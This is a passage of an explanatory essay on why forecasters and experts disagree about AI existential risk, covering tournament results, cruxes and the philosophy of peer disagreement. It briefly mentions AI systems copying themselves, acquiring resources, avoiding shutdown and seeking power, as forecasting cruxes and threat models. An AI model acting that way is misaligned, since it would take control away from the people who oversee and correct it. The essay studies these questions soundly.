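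Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried it, but the results after 80 hours give little reason for optimism. But those results don't show that people in general are this hard to persuade, because the institute had picked skeptics whose estimates were still below 1% after four months in a tournament full of arguments about AI, which ruled out anyone those arguments could easily sway. Many newcomers in the Harvard audience changed their estimates after about an hour.

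### Why no single test would close the gap

The participants and organisers also looked for "cruxes", which are questions that events will answer by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates for 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them. Each participant gave the chance of a "yes" and an estimate of the risk if "yes" turned out to be the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues could then work out the estimate for "no", because a consistent person's credence today is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each answer is:

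P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, given no)

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow that gap by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points.

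Some evidence could still move the skeptics. Karger says they gave a "yes" about a 1% chance but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. By the formula, a "no" would lower the estimate only to about 0.09%. They expected a "no", so they expected their estimate to hardly change. Anyone who starts near zero is in the same position. A person at 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would contribute more than 0.1% to their current estimate.

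The 5% figure also applies to only one question at a time. Several alarming results arriving together could move people much further, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about that.

The two sides would mostly learn from different evidence. The concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment and alignment research, while the skeptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies and from AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Karger adds that a long war between major powers would change the concerned group's estimates a good deal, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. People often argue about economic growth and progress in many ordinary AI abilities, but these were weak cruxes.

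### Closer estimates over a thousand years

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

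The participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one of several severe harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, though the two groups' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 had differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

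Rodriguez took this to mean that the skeptics aren't confident things will go well and just think things will take longer to go badly. That is probably part of it, since the tournament's forecasts also came closer together at later dates. But the new question changed the outcome as well as the deadline. A skeptic could answer 30% because they think AI might make life miserable for centuries, while still thinking it would almost certainly never kill everyone.

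If the skeptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. The concerned group put most of its 40% in that period. Despite their low estimates, the skeptics weren't relaxed about the subject. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to broader views of the world. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants thought about what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, and pointed out that most continents lost many of their large mammals after humans spread across them. Both sides were appealing to history. They disagreed about which part of it AI would resemble, and another year of progress in AI may not tell them. (Philosophers call such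 starting points priors, and whether evidence can dictate them is a separate question.)

The groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. Concerned participants gave weight to arguments with several logical steps, such as the argument from instrumental convergence that AI systems will seek power. The skeptics doubted that such arguments were very useful for forecasting, but said that real demonstrations would change their views. This helps explain why weeks of reading and discussion had so little effect on them.

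It is reasonable to distrust long theoretical arguments, since a mistake at any step can spoil the conclusion. But someone who ignores theory and waits for a demonstration will learn of the danger too late if the first clear one is a disaster. The skeptics replied that people would probably notice and fix dangerous behaviour while AI was still fairly weak. That reply is itself a forecast, and the concerned group disputed it.

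Counting the steps doesn't help either side much. Skeptics said extinction requires many things to go wrong, and concerned participants replied that survival requires many things to go right. Carlsmith's six premises and the four survival stories differ in the same way, since the premises lay out steps to catastrophe and the stories describe ways to avoid it.

The two sides also disagree about how well societies cope with danger. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that skeptics generally see the world as more resilient, and that the two sides differ on how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI. Karger noticed that people's estimates of different risks were correlated in the tournament, which suggests that the estimates reflect something more general than views about AI. That might be a belief that civilisation is fragile, though some people may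 simply give higher estimates than others.

These explanations come mostly from what participants said, and people don't always know why they believe things. Still, the pattern isn't confined to these two experiments. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. This is a judgement about the field rather than an experimental result, and language models drafted most of the report's text under the researchers' direction.

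### Whether track records can break the tie

If talking doesn't settle the matter, you might trust whichever group has been right more often. By mid-2025, events had answered 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

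| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these factors would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who missed that was likely to get all four wrong. Together they are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

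In climate technology, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did and were less accurate. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters generally did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

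The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate participants' short-range forecasts were and how worried they were about long-range risk. It could have missed a modest correlation, because it used only 38 questions, many about unlikely events or slow-changing trends.

A superforecaster who accepts that he badly underestimated AI might not have reason to become much more worried. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration already thought very capable AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so becoming certain of it would change little. The superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100, far below the concerned group's estimates. A mistake about the speed of progress could still matter, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, and because someone who has misjudged AI once has a reason to recheck his other opinions about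 it.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts about AI at regular intervals. In *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel in 2025, the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid progress" scenario. (The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and changed the wording after criticism.) In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in 2022, but even they seem to have been too cautious. That is a good reason to expect capable AI sooner than the typical expert does, but it leaves open how likely such AI is to kill everyone.

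*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) helps explain why skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In the paper, the two psychologists agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who predict political events many years away don't.

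Benchmark scores often follow trends, and a forecaster who gets one wrong can find out within months and try again. Human extinction has no past trend to follow and can happen only once. The only feedback so far is that it hasn't happened, which is the likely result both for someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and for someone who puts it at 20%. A forecaster could become excellent at predicting benchmark scores without practising the judgements that separate those two estimates, such as what goals an advanced AI would have or whether governments could stop it.

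Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals who are skilled at some tasks often don't notice when they move to tasks at which they have no skill, and stay just as confident. This applies to both sides. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions whose answers were known within a couple of years, and AI researchers get their feedback from building systems that have not yet threatened anyone's survival.

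Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, however, and people can sometimes use reasoning to predict things they have never seen. Edmond Halley correctly predicted that a comet would return in 1758, sixteen years after his death. But he used Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers had already tested on the planets. No theory of how advanced AI systems acquire their goals has passed comparable tests.

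People can check some of the judgements behind the estimates before any catastrophe. Researchers can see whether more capable systems try to avoid being shut down, and everyone can see how quickly governments and companies respond when a less dangerous system causes harm. For example, three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates in 2023 because of policy responses.

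## Whether disagreement with an equal should change your estimate

By the end of the 2023 collaboration, each side could explain the other's reasons, but few people had changed their estimates much. Whether that was reasonable depends on how you should respond when someone as capable as you considers the same evidence and reaches a different answer.

An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as good at judging the question as you are. Conciliationism is the view that you should move your credence toward a peer's when you learn that they disagree. The steadfast view is that you may keep your credence if you judged the evidence correctly. Many philosophers hold positions in between.

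### The restaurant bill

In the best-known example, from *Disagreement as Evidence*, the conciliationist philosopher David Christensen imagines that you and a friend often eat out together and split the bill after adding a 20% tip. You each work out the shares in your head. When your answers have differed, a calculator has shown each of you to be right equally often. Tonight you get $43 and she gets $45. Neither of you has drunk more than the other or seems more tired. Many people think you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

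The reasoning behind that verdict has four steps:

1. Your friend is your peer at this kind of sum, as the calculator has shown.
2. At least one of you has made a mistake, and her answer is as good a sign that you made it as your answer is that she did.
3. You may not dismiss her answer by citing the reasoning in dispute. "The share is $43 and she said $45, so she must have slipped up this time" assumes the very thing that her answer puts in doubt.
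4. You therefore have no good reason to favour your own answer, and should move toward hers.

Under the independence principle, you can't cite the disputed reasoning to discount your friend's answer. You can discount it because she is drunk, but not because it differs from yours.

Her answer is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well you have judged the evidence, not about the question itself. In *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Christensen gives an example without any disagreement. A pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen can ruin complex thinking while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She can't reassure herself by arguing that the instruments show enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that her mind must therefore be working. That would be bad reasoning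 even if her sums were correct.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the second step by considering what would happen if you always favoured yourself. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races, and at first you think you are equally good at it. Whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would conclude that you were much the better judge without learning the result of a single race. Elga calls that absurd, and it would be just as absurd if you really were the better judge.

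### Problems with the independence principle

The principle is easier to illustrate than to state precisely. Christensen told Marshall that he had tried hard but still had no formulation he was happy with. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's 2011 wording and offers a replacement. In *From Independence to Conciliationism*, Lord accepts that the motive for the principle is obvious but criticises the step from the principle to conciliationism.

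One apparent counterexample is a variant of the restaurant case. You work out the bill on paper, check it, and repeat it several times with a reliable calculator, always getting $43. Your friend, who has also been writing and pressing buttons, says she has consistently got $45. Many people think you should hardly change your estimate. Critics say this can only be right if you may rely on your own calculation, which the principle forbids.

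Christensen replies that you have another reason. Two people who both checked that carefully would almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened. Perhaps one of you is joking, lying or seriously confused. You can rule these out more securely for yourself than for her. The same reasoning would apply if your answer had been $52.

Someone who has carefully checked a restaurant bill with a calculator can stand firm when a companion gets a different answer, because people who check sums carefully nearly always agree. People who study AI risk carefully often disagree, so having studied it for ten years is a much weaker reason to think that the other person has gone wrong.

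A harder problem arises when somebody challenges nearly everything you believe, including your belief that you can think straight. If you set aside everything in dispute, you have nothing left with which to judge him. If the rule is to move toward his view unless you have an independent reason to doubt him, you must then give up most of your beliefs. Christensen suggests a weaker rule, that you need to move only as far as you have a strong independent reason to trust him.

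The choice between these rules matters for AI risk because nobody has a track record of forecasting existential catastrophes. Under the stricter rule, a skeptic and a worried researcher with no independent reason to doubt each other must both revise their estimates substantially. Under the weaker rule, they may need to revise them much less, because neither has much independent reason to trust the other on this question. But the lack of a track record also gives each of them reason to trust their own estimate less.

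### Whether the original evidence still counts

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks conciliationists give too much weight to opinions and too little to the evidence behind them. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he asks you to suppose that the evidence supports a credence of 20% in some claim. You read it correctly and say 20%, while your peer misreads it and says 80%. If you must both adopt 50%, it makes no difference what the evidence actually supported.

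Splitting the difference with a peer can make an unsupported estimate seem justified. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 30%, but you both misread it, and one of you says 70% and the other 90%. If you both move to the midpoint, 80%, each of you now seems to have a good reason for a high estimate, though neither of you had one before. Two friends who both overestimate AI risk, or both underestimate it, could reassure each other in this way.

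Christensen answers that conciliationism is only a view about how to respond to one kind of evidence, other people's opinions. Responding properly to those opinions doesn't cancel earlier mistakes, and a person who misread the original evidence still has a reason to correct the error. Kelly considers a reply of this sort and finds it odd, because after the first pair settle on 50%, they have the same total evidence and the same credence, yet one of them would be rational and the other would not.

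Kelly thinks you should take your peers' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who has found a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom independently call it unsound. They are wrong, but she should still become less sure, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes without noticing. On his "total evidence view", what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and higher-order evidence, such as your peers' opinions. A strong proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts. The more peers independently give their opinions, the more those opinions count, and with enough of them the original evidence hardly matters.

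Kelly's view supports firm opinions about AI less than the people who hold them might hope. The arguments about AI catastrophe are far less conclusive than a mathematical proof, so the opinions of several independent and capable people should carry considerable weight relative to them. The view is also hard to apply from inside the dispute, because it allows whoever read the evidence correctly to revise their estimate less, and the skeptic and the worried researcher each believe they read it correctly.

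### When people disagree about everything nearby

If you had to give equal weight to the views of every intelligent and well-informed person who disagreed with you, you would probably have to suspend judgement about nearly everything controversial. Elga accepts that you should give equal weight to your peers' views, but he denies that this would make you suspend judgement so widely, because he thinks you have fewer peers than you might suppose.

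Philosophers usually define peers by qualities such as intelligence, care and familiarity with the evidence. Elga instead says that you count someone as your peer on a claim when you think that, if the two of you disagree about it, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken.

Elga's example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether people have souls, what part rights play in ethics and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is clever, honest and well informed, but wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too and doesn't count her as a peer on that subject. Elga thinks that if Ann set aside all the related questions as well as abortion itself, she would lose so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about what she thought of Beth's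 judgement.

Christensen reports the objection that Ann still knows Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, and that if these qualities help people answer hard questions, Ann has an independent reason to take Beth seriously. Elga would answer that Ann and Beth also disagree about which qualities make someone a good judge of ethics.

The two sides in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk differed about how suddenly the world changes, how far to trust theoretical arguments and how well societies cope with danger. Each could use those differences to explain why the other was likely to be wrong about extinction. Superforecasters have good records on other questions, but part of the dispute is whether those records are much evidence of accuracy about extinction.

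However, the two sides had far more in common than Ann and Beth did. They were almost equally confident that very capable AI would exist by 2100, and they could state each other's main arguments. Elga says his view requires people who share much of their outlook to give each other's opinions significant weight, much more than most people do. So on his view, the related disagreements probably don't justify either side in keeping its estimate unchanged.

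### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Many excellent philosophers reject conciliationism, so a conciliationist who regards them as peers should become less confident in it. This seems embarrassing, and it also makes the view unstable, because someone who becomes less confident in conciliationism has less reason to have lowered their confidence. Christensen reports that Elga considers even the possibility of such a conflict enough to rule out a basic principle of rational belief, since the principle could then give incompatible instructions.

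Christensen's defence is that any sensible principle about disagreement can require you to become less confident in the principle itself. His example is a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you think casually about a claim for ten minutes and decide that it is true. You then learn that many people, most of them smarter and better informed than you, have thought about it long and hard and have independently and unanimously rejected it. Under Minimal Humility, you should become less confident in the claim. Hardly anyone would deny this, but the claim could be Minimal Humility itself, and that possibility doesn't make the principle false.

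That answers the charge of incoherence, but the philosophers who disagree with conciliationism are still a reason to doubt it. Christensen admitted to Marshall that he suspects he is a bit more confident in the view than it implies he should be. *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a more recent defence, argues that conciliationism probably follows if higher-order evidence should affect what you believe about the original question, but grants that philosophers have not settled whether it should.

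This gives people with strong views about AI little encouragement, because if they are unsure whether they should move toward their peers' estimates, they are also unsure whether they may keep their own.

### Peers on the whole question or on parts of it

Elga notes that you might count somebody as a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher and a philosopher may be peers on only some of Carlsmith's six premises. The researcher is probably the better judge of what AI systems people will be able to build, while the philosopher is probably better at judging whether losing power to those systems would be a catastrophe. They may well be peers on how governments would respond, because neither has studied the subject.

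They can also be peers on the overall probability without being peers on any part of it, if the strengths of one happen to balance the strengths of the other. In that case, splitting the difference between their totals wastes what each of them knows. Suppose they divide the question into two parts:

| | Chance that people build the systems | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
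| Researcher | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Philosopher | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The average of the two totals is about 7%. But if the researcher is much the better judge of the first part and the philosopher of the second, the best combination is 90% × 50%, or 45%. That is more than four times the higher of their two estimates. If their areas of competence were the other way round, it would be 20% × 5%, or 1%. (The second part of the real question needs a good deal of technical knowledge too, so the division is rarely this clean.)

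The independence principle applies to each part. The researcher may discount the philosopher's 20% because the philosopher has never trained a model and doesn't follow the field, but not merely because 20% seems far too low.

### How an outsider could choose between experts

Someone who is neither a researcher nor a philosopher has to decide how far to trust each of them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses how laypeople should choose between rival experts, and proposes five kinds of evidence they can use. For AI risk, they help less than you might hope:

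- The experts' arguments. An outsider often can't check a technical claim, but can notice whether an expert answers objections or avoids them. This favours good debaters as well as people who are right.
- Agreement from other experts. AI researchers gave answers across nearly the whole scale, so an outsider can find plenty of support for either side.
- Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including through degrees and prizes. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the work behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio are worried about superintelligence, and LeCun is dismissive.
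- Interests and biases. An AI company's employees may gain from playing down the danger, or from making their product sound awesomely powerful. Safety researchers' funding may depend on people taking the danger seriously. A statement counts for more when it goes against the speaker's interests.
- Track records. These are the best guide when they exist, but they cover progress in AI and say little about whether it will kill anyone.

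The tests work better on parts of the question. An outsider who wants to know how soon AI will be able to do some task can look up who predicted earlier advances, and should probably give more weight to AI experts than to superforecasters on that point. They can't make such a comparison for the chance that a very capable system would seek power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on the book's website, they recommend assessing both sides' arguments for yourself and treating any explanation of why the experts disagree as an afterthought. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls judging the issue yourself an "extremely unpromising" way for a novice to choose between experts, because the experts' training gives them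 a large advantage.

There is a good reason to take some of Yudkowsky and Soares's advice and form your own estimate before looking at other people's. If everybody adopted the average opinion before thinking about the question, there would soon be no independent opinions to average. But once you have weighed the arguments, you still have to explain why capable people weighed the same ones and reached a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the quality of the arguments is mostly evident, but their opponents presumably think the same about their own.

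They also argue that the disagreement is a bad sign. Experts in a mature technical field don't usually disagree this much about how a machine will behave, so the dispute suggests that people are building powerful systems they don't understand. They point out that disagreement among physicists about the basic properties of matter was once reassuring, because physicists couldn't build a nuclear bomb while they were still arguing about that. AI companies, however, can make more capable systems without understanding how they work.

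This is a reasonable argument against treating the lack of consensus as evidence of safety, but it also weakens the case for being nearly certain of disaster. Christensen observes that reliable methods tend to produce agreement, so lasting disagreement suggests that people in a field are not forming their beliefs reliably. If AI is at the stage of alchemy, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, then we should be suspicious of confident predictions from its specialists, whether they predict safety or disaster.

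Hinton's figures show what a compromise might look like. Yudkowsky and Soares write that his independent assessment is above 50%, while the range he has given publicly is 10% to 20%. You would expect the lower range from someone who had lowered their estimate a lot because colleagues see less danger.

### What "meeting in the middle" means

Suppose two people decide that they are peers and should meet in the middle. One puts AI existential risk at 0.1% and the other at 20%, which are close to the final medians of the two groups in the 2023 collaboration. The plain average is about 10%. Another method averages the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking the square root, which gives the geometric mean:

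√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 0.0158

Those are odds of about 1 to 63, or a probability of 1.6%. The two "middles" differ by a factor of more than six.

| Method | Compromise | Change in the skeptic's odds | Change in the worried person's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | up about 112-fold | down about 2.2-fold |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | up about 16-fold | down about 16-fold |

A plain average moves both people's estimates by the same number of percentage points, but it changes the skeptic's odds by a much larger factor. The geometric mean of odds changes both people's odds by the same factor, so it treats them equally if you think of evidence as multiplying the odds, as in Bayes' rule.

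The plain average is right if you think one of the two estimates is exactly what the evidence supports and you have no idea which. If 0.1% and 20% are equally likely to be the right figure, the average is 10.05%. The plain average also keeps one extreme opinion from dominating. At the start of the 2023 collaboration, the lowest estimate among the skeptics was 0.0000001%. Combining that with 20% gives 10% by the plain average but only about 0.0016% by the geometric mean of odds. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other person thought.

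The geometric mean of odds works better than the plain average when new evidence arrives. Suppose both people learn something ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If they average their estimates and then update, they reach 53%. If they update separately and then average, they reach 36%. The order shouldn't matter, and with the geometric mean of odds they get about 14% either way.

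*What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) discusses several difficulties in stating precisely what it means to give a peer's opinion equal weight. Christensen doesn't think conciliationists should always split the difference. He imagines a doctor who is 97% confident that she has chosen the right dose of a drug. She asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 96% for the same dose. Any average of their credences would lower her confidence slightly, but she should become more confident, because a second person has reached the same answer.

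### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim if they start with the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current credences. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. This holds even if they have different evidence and don't tell each other what it is.

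For example, somebody draws a card from a set numbered 1 to 9, and Carol and Dan want to know how likely it is to be a 3 or a 4. Carol learns only whether the card is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Dan learns only whether it is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8, or a 9. Both know how the groups work. The card is a 1, so Carol's credence is one third and Dan's is one half.

They tell each other these figures. Carol can infer from Dan's one half only that the card is between 1 and 4, which she already knew. Dan can infer from Carol's one third only that it isn't 7, 8 or 9, which he also knew. Carol then repeats that her credence is one third, and Dan learns from this that the card isn't a 4. If it were, she would have started with the group 4–6, and his answer would have left the 4 as the only possibility, so she would now be certain. Dan's credence therefore falls to one third. They now agree,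 though neither has said which group they were told.

People who argue about AI risk don't meet Aumann's conditions. They don't seem to share a prior, since the two sides in the 2023 collaboration started from different views of how the world changes. Whether rational people can start from different priors depends partly on whether uniqueness is true. People in the debate also don't update perfectly. Bayesian models normally assume that people already see everything that follows from what they know, but much of the debate about AI consists of working out what follows from what.

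Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. Carol can treat Dan's answer as exact information because she knows what he would have said in every case. When a researcher says that her p(doom) is 10%, a listener may not know what she means by doom, let alone what she would have said with different evidence. The 2023 collaboration removed some of that confusion, so the large remaining gap is more likely to come from different priors or imperfect reasoning than from participants not knowing what the others thought.

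### When many opinions count as few

If one friend gets a different answer to a sum, you should reconsider yours. If 99 people you regard as peers work it out independently and agree on a different answer, Elga thinks their view should almost entirely outweigh yours. But their independence is essential. Christensen compares 117 people who each rejected a claim independently with a group in which 116 took the word of the 117th. The second group gives you a much weaker reason to change your mind.

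One person's opinion can depend on another's in subtler ways than copying. Kelly retells the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that people of his generation who studied philosophy at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Each group had found its own teachers' arguments especially persuasive. AI researchers who work in the same laboratory or read the same essays may influence one another in the same way. Kelly adds that if you know two people would respond to the evidence in exactly the same way, their agreement gives you only one piece of evidence, even if they have never had any contact.

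When two people agree, the estimate their combined evidence supports can depend on where they started and whether they relied on the same evidence. Suppose both put AI existential risk at 10%. If they each started at 1% and were moved by independent evidence, their combined evidence supports about 55%, because each body of evidence multiplied the odds by 11. If they started at 1% and read the same report, it supports 10%. If they each started at 50% and independent evidence brought them down, it supports about 1%. An outsider who knows only that both say 10% can't tell which case applies.

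Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than AI researchers' estimates do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting. At their default settings, the models had a median answer of 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points among the models and 23 among the researchers.

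Kauk doesn't regard the models' answers as independent judgments. If 241 independent experts had agreed that closely, anyone whose estimate was far from 10% would have had a strong reason to reconsider. But developers trained the models on much of the same human writing, which may well have included the survey question and its published results, and trained them to respond in similar ways. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appeared in 18% of the models' explanations. Newer models' answers were closer together than those of older models, perhaps because the newer models had more training data in common.

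A standard formula shows how little such numbers can be worth. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of the 241 models had a correlation of 0.5, the models would count as about two independent opinions. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as fewer than ten, and adding another thousand models would hardly help. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring the errors would require knowing the right answer. It can't be inferred from the models' close agreement either, since they could all be wrong by about the same amount.

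More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave about 7% at the lowest prices and about 13% at the highest. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of AI, or they may just reproduce a different part of what people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist in models whose training data leave out all published estimates. If they did, the models could not be repeating a published figure, though they would still have learned from many of the same arguments.

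## Whether the same evidence can support different estimates

A skeptic might put AI existential risk at 1% and a researcher might put it at 50%, even after both have read the same papers, seen the same demonstrations and heard each other out. Conciliationism is about whether they should now revise their estimates toward each other's. A separate question is whether both could have judged the evidence rationally before they met.

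### Uniqueness and permissivism

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defines uniqueness as the claim that, for any body of evidence E and any proposition P, only one attitude toward P is consistent with being rational and having evidence E. Permissivism is the denial of this, so it holds that at least one body of evidence allows more than one rational attitude to some proposition. Applied to credences, uniqueness means that if everything we know about AI supports 7%, then someone with the same evidence who says 8% is at least slightly irrational. (Some defenders of uniqueness, according to *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, would say that the one rational attitude can be a range that includes both figures.)

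Permissivists reject uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports at most one credence in any claim. A single exception would refute uniqueness, but an exception on another subject would not settle whether the evidence on AI is also an exception. Many permissivists accept that some evidence allows only one credence, such as 50% for heads if you know that a coin is fair. A permissivist about AI risk therefore has to show that the evidence on AI allows several estimates, and how far apart they can be.

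The strongest reason to doubt uniqueness is that nothing seems able to determine an exact credence. Schoenfield asks what your credence should be that more than three hundred elephants exist. You should obviously be very confident, but general principles such as "infer the best explanation" don't favour one exact number over others close to it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would, and failed. Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't settle the number for AI either, because the result depends on how you divide them. Dividing them into doom and no doom gives doom a 50% chance, while dividing them into extinction, disempowerment and neither gives it 67%.

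This makes it hard to believe that someone who estimates 8% must be irrational because the right answer is 7%. It gives much less reason to think that a skeptic who estimates 1% and a researcher who estimates 50% are both rational, because a range can have vague edges and still be narrow.

### Feldman's detectives

The philosopher Feldman argues in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* that epistemic peers who have shared all their evidence cannot reasonably hold opposite beliefs. He imagines a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, but knows that only one of them is guilty. Feldman argues that she should suspend judgement, because the evidence against Lefty is also evidence that Righty is innocent. She should do so even if she learned about Lefty first and had already decided that he did it. For the same reason, two detectives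 with this evidence could not reasonably choose different suspects.

The detectives might disagree because they weigh the evidence differently, with one finding Lefty's embezzlement from the firm more incriminating and the other Righty's possible affair. Feldman replies that if they have reasons for these weightings, they can discuss them and find out which fact matters more, and that otherwise they have no good basis for preferring one suspect. He argues similarly that once two people discover that their worldviews start from different assumptions, each needs a reason to prefer their own.

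Feldman concludes that in some disagreements one side has misjudged the evidence, as believers in astrology have. In harder cases, where thoughtful people disagree and neither side has a good reason to think the other made the mistake, he thinks both should suspend judgement.

His argument covers less of the AI dispute than it first seems. In his account, a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 15% both think humanity will probably avoid it, so they don't disagree in his sense, although they might want very different laws. He also doesn't say what probability someone who suspends judgement should assign. It needn't be 50%, since a person with no firm view about AI can still think extinction less likely than survival.

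### White's pills

Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, objects that permissivism makes rational beliefs arbitrary. Schoenfield sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose your evidence allows you either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it.
2. You could study the evidence and reach one of those beliefs. Or you could swallow a pill, picked at random from two, that gives you one of them.
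3. Either method leaves you with a belief that the evidence allows, so you have no reason to think that studying the evidence is more likely to lead you to the truth.
4. That is absurd, so the evidence cannot allow both beliefs.

Applied to AI risk, the argument is that if estimates of 1% and 50% are both rational on the same evidence, a researcher could choose between them by tossing a coin instead of spending ten years reading.

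Schoenfield's reply depends on what she calls epistemic standards, a person's way of getting from evidence to beliefs. People regard their own standards as a good guide to the truth. If the pill changed the researcher's belief but not her standards, she might end up with a belief that is unjustified by those standards. If it changed her standards too, she would later be satisfied with the result, but she has no reason now to expect the new standards to be as good a guide to the truth. In either case, she will prefer to study the evidence.

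White can ask why Schoenfield trusts her own standards if others are equally rational. Schoenfield admits that she has no reason independent of those standards, but replies that defenders of uniqueness can't justify theirs independently either. This also answers Feldman's demand that people give reasons for their starting points, since nobody could justify every starting point. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, thinks that Schoenfield's appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem.

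A researcher normally defends her estimate by citing evidence and arguments. Schoenfield thinks a researcher can do this while accepting that others may reasonably weigh them differently.

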